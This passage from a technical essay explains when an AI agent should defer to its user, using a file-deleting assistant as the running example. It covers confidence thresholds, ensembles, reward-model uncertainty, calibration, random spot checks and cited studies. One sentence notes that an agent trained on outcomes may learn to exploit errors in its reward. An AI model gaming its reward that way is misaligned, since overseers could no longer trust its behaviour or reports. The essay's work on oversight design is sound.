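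Their remedy is a separate threshold for each decision boundary, meaning the edge of each area in which the classifier predicts a particular action. The agent sets some demonstrations aside, trains on the rest and checks its predictions on the ones it set aside. If $M_i$ is the set of mistakes made at boundary $i$, the threshold there is their average confidence:

$$
\tau_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{x\in M_i}c(x).
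$$

Suppose the tidying agent wrongly predicted approval for three old drafts, with confidences of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.84. The threshold for old drafts becomes 0.72. If the agent made no mistakes on generated files, their threshold is zero, and it deletes them whenever they pass the distance test.

This rule adapts well to the data but is not cautious. The draft with a confidence of 0.84 is a known mistake, yet it would still exceed the threshold. Chernova and Veloso chose the average so that a few noisy examples would not dominate, and they suggest using the maximum or the standard deviation for a more conservative threshold. A threshold of zero can also rest on very little evidence, since twenty correct predictions in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. The rule also does not account for the loss from an error.

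### Confident mistakes on a simulated road

Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated motorway. The agent drives at a fixed 60 miles per hour among slower cars, and at each step it can stay in its lane or shift left or right. Its state is its lane and noisy measurements of the distance to the nearest car in each of three lanes. Every version of the agent began with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of the teacher's driving. The researchers then measured the share of time each trained agent spent touching another car on a road it had not trained on.

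| Source of further demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own choice | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Requests, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Requests, adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher's corrections only | 547 | 0% |
| Requests with adjustable thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

This small 2009 experiment had one teacher, who was also one of the researchers, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Adjustable thresholds halved both the demonstrations and the collisions. But both versions that relied on requests alone stopped asking while they were still hitting cars, usually by merging too close to another vehicle. They were confident in every state they met, and a confidence threshold can't catch mistakes that an agent makes confidently.

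The teacher caught those mistakes by watching the car. When it did something wrong, the teacher supplied the right action, and the agent stored that action with the state in which it had made the bad decision. In the full method, 83% of all demonstrations came from the agent's requests, but corrections made up 73% of the last hundred. In the test with corrections alone, the researchers slowed the simulation from five frames per second to two so the teacher could keep up.

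The agent that learned only from corrections, without making requests, needed fewer demonstrations than the full method, but it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full method. It could learn from a mistake only after making it, and the teacher had to watch it constantly.

An agent saves the user no work if the user has to watch every deletion. The Trash and a list of recent deletions let the user correct mistakes later, but people seldom notice a missing file until they need it. The agent could instead ask occasionally about a deletion it is already confident in, which takes the user less effort than watching them all. If it picked these deletions at random from the confident cases, the answers would show how often it is confidently wrong. Its ordinary queries can't show this because they cover only cases where it is unsure.

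Ambiguous cases cause a different problem, because the agent may never stop asking. Chernova and Veloso describe an agent with an obstacle straight ahead and free space on both sides. The teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right, for no particular reason, so the data always conflict and the agent asks every time it meets an obstacle. The tidying agent would also keep asking about two identical copies of a photo if the user didn't care which one it deleted. Chernova and Veloso later had the agent detect such conflicts and record that either action is acceptable. This works only if the person is indifferent. A user who keeps some screenshots and deletes others may have good reasons that the agent can't see.

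### Asking when trained copies disagree

A state's distance from the training data is hard to measure directly when the state is an image or a long document. The designer can test for it indirectly with an *ensemble*, which is several copies of the same model, each trained from a different random start or on a different random sample of the data. The copies all learn much the same thing about states near the training data, but nothing forces them to agree about states far from it, so disagreement is a sign that a state is unfamiliar.

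An ensemble can also separate the two kinds of case. Suppose five copies estimate the probability that the user would approve a deletion:

| File | Estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Disk image | 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The copies all give the screenshot a probability near 50%, but their predictions for the disk image differ from one another. A gate that used only the average prediction would treat the two files the same way.

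*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses this idea to decide when a learner may take over from an expert. The learner acts only if it passes two checks. The *doubt rule* requires the variance among its networks' actions to be below a limit. The *discrepancy rule* requires their average action to be close to the expert's, so the expert's action has to be available for comparison.

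To compare the two rules, they trained ten networks to balance a pendulum and adjusted the limits so that each rule let the learner act in the same share of states. The states allowed by the doubt rule clustered around those the expert had demonstrated, while those allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered and included dangerous states where the learner and the expert agreed by chance. In a second test, with a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a newer method for robots in fast-moving tasks, still uses the two rules together as its baseline.

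The doubt rule assumes that familiar states are safe. Menda and colleagues point out that this fails at bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to danger. The copies of a model can also agree and still be wrong. If every copy has learned to approve deletions based on a file's age, they will all agree about an old file that the user wrote by hand. For this reason, theorems about disagreeing models generally assume that at least one of them is right.

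Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, dealt with bottlenecks by adding an estimate of risk. Their robot asks for help if

$$
\text{novelty}(s)>\delta\quad\text{or}\quad\text{risk}(s,a)>\beta.
$$

Novelty is the variance among the ensemble's proposed actions. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current state. This estimate is reliable only near its training data, so the robot uses it only in states that are not novel.

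The supervisor states how often the robot may ask, instead of choosing $\delta$ and $\beta$ directly. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks in states whose novelty or risk is in the top 1% of those it has visited. In practice, it switched to the human in 1.15% of steps because of novelty and 0.79% because of risk. Like any fixed budget of queries, this doesn't account for how bad a failure would be.

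The simulated robot's main task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training with both tests, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either test was removed and 57 when the human supervisor decided when to step in. Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With both tests, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the best alternatives, and interrupted people 7.9 times, compared with 10 or more.

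The risk here is of failing at the task, not of the user objecting. For a tidying agent, the closest equivalent is the loss $L$. A signed lease in a familiar folder is like a bottleneck because the agent has seen many similar files, but a mistake would still be serious. Even where the risk estimate fits the task, the method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and success, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

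Newer systems try to learn when to ask instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows that, in simulated driving, a fixed limit on uncertainty triggers requests at different times than human experts step in, and trains a model to imitate the experts' timing. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses records of how helpful past interventions were and how well the robot progressed alone, so that the robot asks when help is likely to make a difference. The robot sent fewer unnecessary alerts and explored more efficiently, which helped novice supervisors without slowing down experts. The likely benefit of help is a better basis for a gate than uncertainty, since a robot can be very uncertain in a situation where a person couldn't help either.

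### Uncertain reward models

Reward models raise the same problem on a larger scale. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two language model answers they would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the language model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a gate that passes some comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a slower, stronger model.

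The reward model computes a raw score $g$, which is close to zero when the two answers look about equally good, and a factor $u$, which grows with the pair's distance from the training data. The final score is $g/u$, so predictions about unfamiliar pairs move towards 50/50. The gate for consulting a stronger judge uses only $u$, because the judge may well be more accurate when the reward model was trained on nothing similar, but probably won't settle a comparison on which people disagree.

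On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time. Sending the least familiar 9.2% to the judge raised this to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% for sending the same number at random. On the harder RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% when the judge handled 44% of the comparisons, compared with 77.1% when the comparisons sent to it were chosen at random. The judge alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench.

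Comparison with the random baseline shows that $u$ contains useful information, but not that using it works better than sending close calls to the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives some support for the second claim. It warns against sending cases to a stronger judge only because the top scores are close, since a small gap can also reflect the difficulty of the prompt. It recommends measuring how much the judge's score varies across repeated queries, and calls random selection a strong baseline.

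Xu and colleagues also explain why the variance of scores in a naive ensemble can look like disagreement when there is none. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the utilities, so two copies of the model can make identical predictions from very different scores. An ensemble that learns from comparisons should therefore measure disagreement using differences or probabilities rather than raw scores.

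The helper here is another model, although Xu and colleagues mention human annotators as a future option. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, developed a more general rule in which the helper can be a human expert or a stronger model. They split the expected loss from a prediction into an irreducible part $I$, which remains even if one knows the true probabilities, and a reducible part $R$, which comes from the weaker model's ignorance. The options then cost

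$$
\text{predict: } I+R,\qquad \text{ask the helper: } I+\alpha,\qquad \text{abstain: } \beta,
$$

where $\alpha$ is the price of asking and $\beta$ the penalty for giving no answer. Asking beats predicting only if $R$ is greater than $\alpha$. If $I$ is large, abstaining may be better than either.

This would be bad advice about the screenshots for an agent that asks its own user. The helper in the formula has the probabilities but not the outcome, so its answer can only be that the user keeps half of such files, whereas the user can look at the particular screenshot and decide. Abstaining on ambiguous cases makes sense when the agent consults a stronger model about what the user would want, but much less when it can ask the user.

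Estimating $I$ and $R$ separately requires more than one answer to the same question. Suppose 100 files all have a score of 0.5. If the user's answer on each is a toss-up, two independent answers to the same file will differ half the time. If the user would always approve 50 of them and always refuse the other 50, the answers will never differ. With only one answer per file, there would be about 50 approvals and 50 refusals in either case. Peale and colleagues had data with several annotators per item. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses several annotators, and measures ambiguity by disagreement among them and unfamiliarity by disagreement among trained copies. An agent with one user would have to ask that person the same question twice, preferably after they had forgotten their first answer.

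On artificial data, separating reducible from irreducible loss clearly beat a gate based on total uncertainty. On three real data sets of images and sentences, it made little difference once the underlying model was well calibrated. Items with a large irreducible loss also tended to have a large reducible loss, so both methods selected mostly the same cases. Peale and colleagues suspect that the training process or their way of grouping items caused this correlation, since the amount of human disagreement in the data varied considerably.

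### Does the choice of measure change what the agent does?

There are many ways to compute uncertainty, but little evidence that the choice between them matters. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared uncertainty methods for reward models, found that the model's size and initialization had the most effect on accuracy and calibration. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) asked whether swapping one uncertainty measure for another in a gate changes the agent's decisions.

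One study compared seven measures on three sets of recordings, using a classifier that had to recognise what a person was doing. Four measures used the classifier's output probabilities. Two came from running the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off, and the last came from an ensemble of three classifiers. To make the comparison fair, the study set each threshold so that the system acted on the same share of cases under every measure.

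On EGO4D, a set of first-person videos, six other confidence measures each agreed with the simplest one on at least 97.8% of decisions to act or defer. Moving the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the measure. Acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while switching between two of the simple measures changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple navigation simulation, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as looser thresholds allowed the robot to act more often, but it barely changed between measures.

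None of the uncertainty measures helped much until the classifier was reasonably accurate. Gaus and colleagues trained it on between 5% and 70% of the data and found that uncertainty began to identify errors reliably once accuracy reached about 33% on one data set, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on the third. A new tidying agent may therefore need to ask about everything at first, as in Confidence-Based Autonomy, until its confidence becomes a useful guide to when it is wrong.

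The results for unfamiliar cases were much worse. The researchers left a fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether uncertainty was higher when those activities appeared. On EGO4D, a randomly chosen new activity had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen known one only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The classifier's average confidence was 74% on activities it had never seen and 66% on those it had. This is probably because the new activities looked like familiar ones and the classifier confidently assigned them to the nearest match. When the left-out activities were the rarest ones, which were probably more distinctive, the 35% figure rose to 67%.

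These figures are for a measure computed from the output probabilities, so a larger ensemble or a distance test could still do better. But they show that a score can rank errors well among known cases and fail completely on new ones. For the tidying agent, setting the threshold well and adding a separate check for unfamiliar files matter more than choosing between similar confidence formulas. The password spreadsheet remains the hard case because it resembles files the agent knows.

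### Doubt about the request

The instruction itself is another source of uncertainty for an agent that runs on a language model. If a user writes "Tidy my laptop", it's unclear whether shared folders are included. The agent might be sure that deleting a shared draft would make the laptop tidier and still not know whether the user wanted it to change anything in that folder.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested a simple way to separate these doubts. At each step, the prompt requires the model to give two numbers from 0 to 1. *Request uncertainty* $u$ is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they haven't stated, and 1 if essential details are missing. *Action confidence* is how likely the chosen action is to make progress on the goal as the model understands it. The model must assess $u$ before choosing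 an action and must ask for clarification if $u\ge 0.5$.

For a gate, it is useful to classify doubt about a request by the kind of answer that would remove it. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't help much because, as Matsnev notes, following earlier work, the same doubt is irreducible if the agent has to act now and reducible if it can ask.

Matsnev tested models in a simulated web shop and a simulated household, making half of the tasks vague, for example by removing a product's colour or the place where an object should go. GPT-5.1 and four open-weight models, all well behind today's best, attempted 100 tasks in each setting. Matsnev scored them using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of vague requests the agent caught.

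| | Household | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Averaged over the five models, the separate score was clearly better than either alternative. But an agent that asked for clarification on every task would get an F1 of 0.67, because half of its questions would be warranted and it would miss no task that needed one. The new method only matched that F1 in the household and fell well short of it in the shop, where its decisions about whether to ask were right 49% of the time. The comparison supports separating the two kinds of doubt, but these models were still poor at judging whether a request was complete.

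The extra instructions may also have distracted the models from the task. Average success over five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with two, a drop that could partly be due to chance. GPT-5.1's success on a set of realistic websites fell much further, from 32.1% to 19.2%. When Matsnev read failed runs, he found long discussions of whether the goal was clear, followed by very little thought about the action.

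The best threshold for $u$ also depended on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 almost never output a value that high.

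## Calibration that holds on average but fails in a region

The formulas for the threshold assume that the human model is *calibrated*: of all the deletions to which it gives a 97% chance of approval, the user would approve 97%. If $Y=1$ means that the user would approve and $Y=0$ that they would not, the condition is

$$
P(Y=1\mid \hat p=q)=q\quad\text{for every score } q.
$$

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by score, often ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases the user approved:

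$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{approved}_m-\text{score}_m\bigr|,
$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose 600 predictions average 0.95 and the user approves 93% of them, while 400 average 0.75 and the user approves 65%. The ECE is $0.6\times0.02+0.4\times0.10=0.052$.

ECE changes with the width of the bins, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) notes. A model can also get a perfect ECE by giving every file the same score, equal to the user's overall approval rate, but that score is no use to a gate. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) relies mainly on measures that also penalise uninformative predictions, such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. For a gate, the most serious weakness of ECE is that errors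 in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

### The shared-folder error

Suppose the tidying agent proposes 1,000 deletions and the human model scores all of them at about 0.97.

| Folder | Proposals | User would approve | Approval rate | Unwanted deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 900 | 891 | 99% | 9 |
| Shared | 100 | 79 | 79% | 21 |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% | 30 |

The ECE is zero, because all the predictions fall in one bin and the user would approve exactly 97% of them. Yet 21 of the 30 errors are in a tenth of the cases, and with a threshold of 0.95 the agent would make them all without asking.

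If each query has a loss of 1 and each unwanted deletion a loss of 20, the agent should ask about the shared files, since deleting one without asking has an expected loss of $0.21\times20=4.2$. Deleting all 1,000 files without asking gives a total loss of 600, and asking about all of them gives 1,000. Asking only about the shared files gives 280, with 100 from queries and 180 from the nine mistakes in personal folders.

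In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same cancellation with a weather forecast. The forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, perhaps in different seasons, but it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. The forecasts can be right on average even though they are wrong every day. They point out that a model of musical taste could be wrong about different age groups in the same way.

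### What current measurements show

Published calibration errors for reward models can be very low. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% for a model trained on ordinary users' interactions with chatbots. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 26.7% for an untuned baseline and 5.2% after training. In *RewardUQ*'s calibration tests, all the uncertainty methods stayed below 10%. But *WildReward* adjusted its scores on half of a benchmark and measured calibration on the other half, so its figure only measures calibration on cases like those used for the adjustment.

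Calibration error can be much higher on harder cases. Radharapu and colleagues tested *LLM judges*, language models that compare answers in place of a person, on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, and on the more difficult JudgeBench. The table gives the ECE of each judge's stated confidence.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 70B | 4.5% | 14.5% |
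| Qwen 32B | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| J1 Llama 70B | 7.8% | 15.5% |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 4.3% | 11.3% |

Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges state high confidence too often, which looks like good calibration on easy comparisons because most of the answers are right. On a test set with nine RewardBench comparisons for every one from JudgeBench, J1 Llama 8B would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 3.3%, even though its confidence is off by 26 points on the JudgeBench comparisons, which make up a tenth of the set.

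Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench and found ECEs from 12% to 74%. GPT-4o was right half the time and had an ECE of 39%. It gave many of its judgments a confidence of 90% or more, high enough for a gate to let an agent act. Stronger models have replaced these, but other kinds of model are also overconfident on hard problems. *Process reward models* estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will turn out right. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they overestimate this chance, and do so more on harder problems and when a weaker model wrote the solution.

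Most of these tests measure whether a judge picks the correct answer or the one people in general prefer. They don't measure how well calibrated a model is for a particular user, which a gate depends on.

### Why some regions go wrong

A model with few labels in a region relies on what it learned elsewhere. If the user has answered hundreds of questions about personal folders and five about shared ones, the model will largely treat shared files like personal ones. The five answers can also mislead, since a user who approves 79% of shared deletions has a 31% chance of approving all of the first five. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes this kind of overconfidence in reward models that infer a user's preferences from a few observations. Its method represents each user by a range of possible preferences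 and makes less confident predictions when the range is wide. The method improved calibration in most tests.

The model may also lack a relevant feature. If its inputs don't show whether a folder is shared, 0.97 is the most accurate score it can give any of the 1,000 files, however much data it has. General-purpose reward models have a similar problem with individual users, because they learn what people tend to prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that even strong models did poorly at predicting individual preferences, and that larger models didn't always do better. The 20-billion-parameter version of one model scored lower than the 7-billion version on all three measures.

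Calibration also depends on the cases a model is used on, so a model can lose it without changing. For example, a user who starts a joint project may become much more careful about drafts. *PEARL* (2026) tested learning methods on changing preferences. After the preferences flipped, a model that had stopped learning kept predicting rewards of 0.9 to 1.0, while the observed rewards levelled off at about 0.55. Models that kept learning recovered their calibration.

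Neural networks can be very confident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this almost always happens in classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each. An input that moves steadily away from the data eventually stays within one region, where the gap between the scores for "approve" and "refuse" usually keeps growing with distance. The network turns this gap into a probability, so the probability approaches 0 or 1.

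Suppose each year since the user last opened a file adds 0.5 to the gap. After two years the predicted probability of approval is $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. After twenty years it is $1/(1+e^{-10})=0.99995$, even if the training data contained no file that had gone unopened for more than two years. The agent would then delete a family archive that had gone unopened for twenty years, because the model predicts approval with near certainty.

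Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that, far enough from the data, this class outweighs the original ones. Both methods help with the archive but not with a shared draft of ordinary size, type and age, because the draft isn't far from the data.

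### Imitating someone who knows more

An agent that learns by copying its user has another problem, because users act on knowledge the agent doesn't have. Suppose a user deletes 80% of old drafts and keeps the rest because colleagues have said which ones are finished. The user never hesitates, so the record contains deletions and refusals but no questions. An agent that imitates this record won't ask questions either.

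If $h$ is the fact that the agent can't observe, here whether the draft is finished, the imitator takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$
P(a\mid s)=\sum_h P(a\mid s,h)\,P(h\mid s).
$$

Choosing an action this way is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, in proportion to how likely each value is, and then doing what the user would do if that value were known to be true. The agent deletes 80% of the drafts, but not the same 80% that the user would delete. A fifth of the drafts it deletes are unfinished, and the user never deleted an unfinished draft, so the agent wrongly deletes 16% of all drafts.

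The probability of 0.80 is correct, and a gate with a threshold of 0.95 would make the agent ask. The agent becomes overconfident when it copies the user's actions directly, including how often the user stops to check. If the user consults a colleague about 5% of files, the agent learns to ask about 5%, however little information it has. A language model can become overconfident in the same way when it learns from text by people who looked things up before they wrote.

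An agent can also learn to make checks it doesn't need. If it learns from a user who opens every file before deleting it, it may do the same even when it has already read the files. This wastes time but is less dangerous than a missing check, which may go unnoticed because the record doesn't show what the user knew. Training the agent on the results of its actions encourages it to match its confidence to its knowledge, because overconfidence and underconfidence both reduce its reward. However, it may also learn to exploit errors in the reward.

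### Underconfident regions and a single threshold

Where the human model is underconfident, the agent asks questions whose answers it could have predicted. Suppose 500 more proposals score 0.90. Of these, 400 are to delete program-generated exports, and the user would approve 396. The other 100 are to delete old drafts, and the user would approve 54. The user would therefore approve 450 of the 500, so the score again looks perfectly calibrated. The table gives the losses with the same costs as before.

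| Rule | Exports | Drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95: ask about all | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Threshold 0.90: delete all | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Delete exports, ask about drafts | 80 | 100 | 180 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the user answers 400 questions about exports and says yes to 396. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 reduces the total loss by 320 on exports but increases it by 820 on drafts. Raising the threshold above 0.97 would catch the 21 shared-folder errors, but the agent would also ask 900 questions about personal folders to prevent nine others.

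Radharapu and colleagues ran into the same conflict when they tried to correct their judges' overconfidence. They trained *linear probes*, simple models that use a judge's internal activity to estimate how likely the judge's verdict is to be right. On JudgeBench, the probes' ECE was between 5% and 14%, better than that of the judges' stated confidence in every case. On RewardBench, it was between 7% and 19%, mostly much worse than that of the stated confidence, because the probes underestimated how likely the judges were to be right on easy comparisons.

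### Asking more can widen the gaps

Raising the threshold normally makes an agent more accurate on the decisions it still takes alone, but this may not hold in every region. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They used five image and text datasets in which classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

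On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifier answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained much less. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only the half of cases it was most confident about. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photos, the worst group's accuracy fell.

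In a region where calibration fails, passing hesitant cases to a person can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, because its errors there are often confident. Suppose a model decides 100 cases in such a region. It is confident in 50 and gets 20 of them right, and it is hesitant in the other 50 and gets 35 right. Its overall accuracy is 55%. If it passes the hesitant cases to a person, its accuracy on the rest falls to 40%.

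Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them across the groups without regard to confidence. The real classifiers did worse on the weakest group, so relying on confidence favoured the groups they already classified well.

In the example of 100 cases, the total number of errors still falls from 45 to 30 if the person answers correctly. But a designer who sees average accuracy improve may wrongly conclude that the decisions the agent still makes alone are safe everywhere. Jones and colleagues got much better results by training the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group before it declined any cases. This method requires group labels in the training data.

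### Confident errors go uncorrected

Ordinary queries won't reveal the shared-folder error, because the agent doesn't ask when its confidence is 0.97. The 21 unwanted deletions won't enter the training data unless the user notices a missing file and complains.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analyse this problem for a language model whose answers a human expert can review. The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it finds out whether an answer was right only by sending that answer to the expert. If it relies on the average result so far, a few lucky cases can make that average too high, and the system then stops collecting the labels that would correct it. When the average is too low, the system keeps asking and the new labels correct the error, so the errors that remain over time are mostly overconfidence.

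Some other systems have the reverse problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that in fraud detection, people may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if the system let it through. In both settings, the system's decisions determine which of its mistakes it can learn from.

Saketos and colleagues have the system act on a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the answers so far. If all $n$ answers in a category have been approvals, their formula for this lower bound reduces to

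$$
\underline h=e^{-\phi/n},\qquad \phi=\ln T+\ln\ln T,
$$

where $T$ is the total number of decisions to be made. For $T=1{,}000$, $\phi$ is 8.84, and an agent with a threshold of 0.95 would need 173 approvals in a row before it could delete files in that category alone. In shared folders, where the user refuses a fifth of deletions, that won't happen. In personal folders, with an approval rate of 99%, it would take about 360 answers.

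That is a lot of questions for one user, and more categories require more questions. Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning is close to the lowest possible, but they assume that accuracy at each confidence level stays constant. Once an agent has shown that it is accurate enough to act alone, it may stop asking, and then it won't notice if the user's preferences change.

### Random checks

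Occasional random checks on confident deletions avoid this. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a scheme of this kind, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Whenever a system needs a human's judgment, it consults the human with a very small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it does, it predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

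Because the human answers rarely, they can spend minutes or hours on a decision that the machine made in a second. The system then learns to predict careful judgments instead of hurried ones. Christiano argues against reducing the rate of consultation to zero, because the predictor needs data and people who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to be doing.

An agent that checks 1% of proposals would be slow to expose the shared-folder error. Of 1,000 proposals, it checks ten, and on average only one of those is in a shared folder. The table shows how long it takes to find evidence of the error.

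| Evidence | Checks in shared folders | Proposals needed | Unwanted shared deletions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal, on average | 4.8 | 4,800 | 100 |
| 95% chance of at least one refusal | 13 | 13,000 | 270 |
| Good evidence of miscalibration | 25 | 25,000 | 520 |

A single refusal is weak evidence that the score is wrong, because even if the true approval rate were 97%, 13 checks would produce at least one refusal about a third of the time. With 25 checks, the designer can treat three or more refusals as a warning. That many would occur 92% of the time at the actual approval rate of 79%, but only 4% of the time if the score were right.

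By then the agent has made about 250 checks across all folders, with seven or eight refusals, the number expected at a score of 0.97. The designer will find the problem only by sorting the answers by folder. But sorting by many features produces false alarms. With 25 checks in each of 20 perfectly calibrated regions, the test would flag about one region on average.

If the designer suspects shared folders, the agent can check a quarter of the deletions there, which means 25 checks within the first 1,000 proposals. About 16 unwanted deletions would still get through. Random checks everywhere are still useful for regions that nobody has thought of. Christiano's much lower rate makes sense when many machines share one predictor and pool their answers. A tidying agent that learns one person's preferences can't pool answers so easily. At a rate of 0.001%, it would check one shared-folder deletion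 in every million proposals.

### Recalibrating the score

Once the designer has labels, the simplest repair is to adjust the scores. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of each score by a constant $T$, and *Platt scaling* fits both a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$
\hat p_{\text{temp}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}\hat p}{T}\right),\qquad
\hat p_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(a\operatorname{logit}\hat p+b),
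$$

where $\operatorname{logit}\hat p=\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$ and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability. With $T=2$, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85.

These methods work well when a model is overconfident everywhere by a similar amount, but they can't fix the shared-folder error. They use only the score, so two files that both start at 0.97 end up with the same score. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, it has the same effect on the gate as moving the threshold.

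An adjustment fitted in one region can also make calibration worse in another. Afrin and Shihab had 13 language models judge whether answers were correct in eight domains, including mathematics, summaries and code. Platt scaling fitted in one domain made calibration worse in 34% of transfers to another, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain made it worse in 9%. These percentages are rough because the judges were mostly small models and each domain had only 40 questions, but a few labels from the new domain were clearly more useful than a larger number from a different one.

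Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled data can't replace those labels without further assumptions. Two users might have identical files and identical scores but give opposite answers about shared folders. No method can tell them apart without asking, and any method that doesn't ask will have a calibration error of at least 25% for one user in some such pair.

*Calibration by region* fits a separate adjustment for each type of folder. In the example, it would lower the shared-folder scores to 0.79 and raise the others to 0.99, so the ordinary threshold of 0.95 would work for both. Estimating the 79% to within five points takes about 255 labels, but fewer would show that it is well below 95%. The main difficulty is choosing the regions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that separate recalibration stops working when groups overlap or are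 too numerous to list. A file that is shared, old and a PDF might get three different scores from three separate adjustments. Combining three of just 20 yes-or-no features gives 9,120 possible groups.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires one score to be calibrated on many overlapping groups at once. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if case $x$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise. For every group in a chosen collection and every range of scores $I$, the condition is

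$$
\left|\,\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-\hat p(x))\,g(x)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat p(x)\in I\}\bigr]\right|\le\alpha,
$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the score is in the range and $\alpha$ is the permitted error. In the shared-folder example, the left-hand side is $0.1\times0.18=0.018$, so the score fails if $\alpha$ is 0.01.

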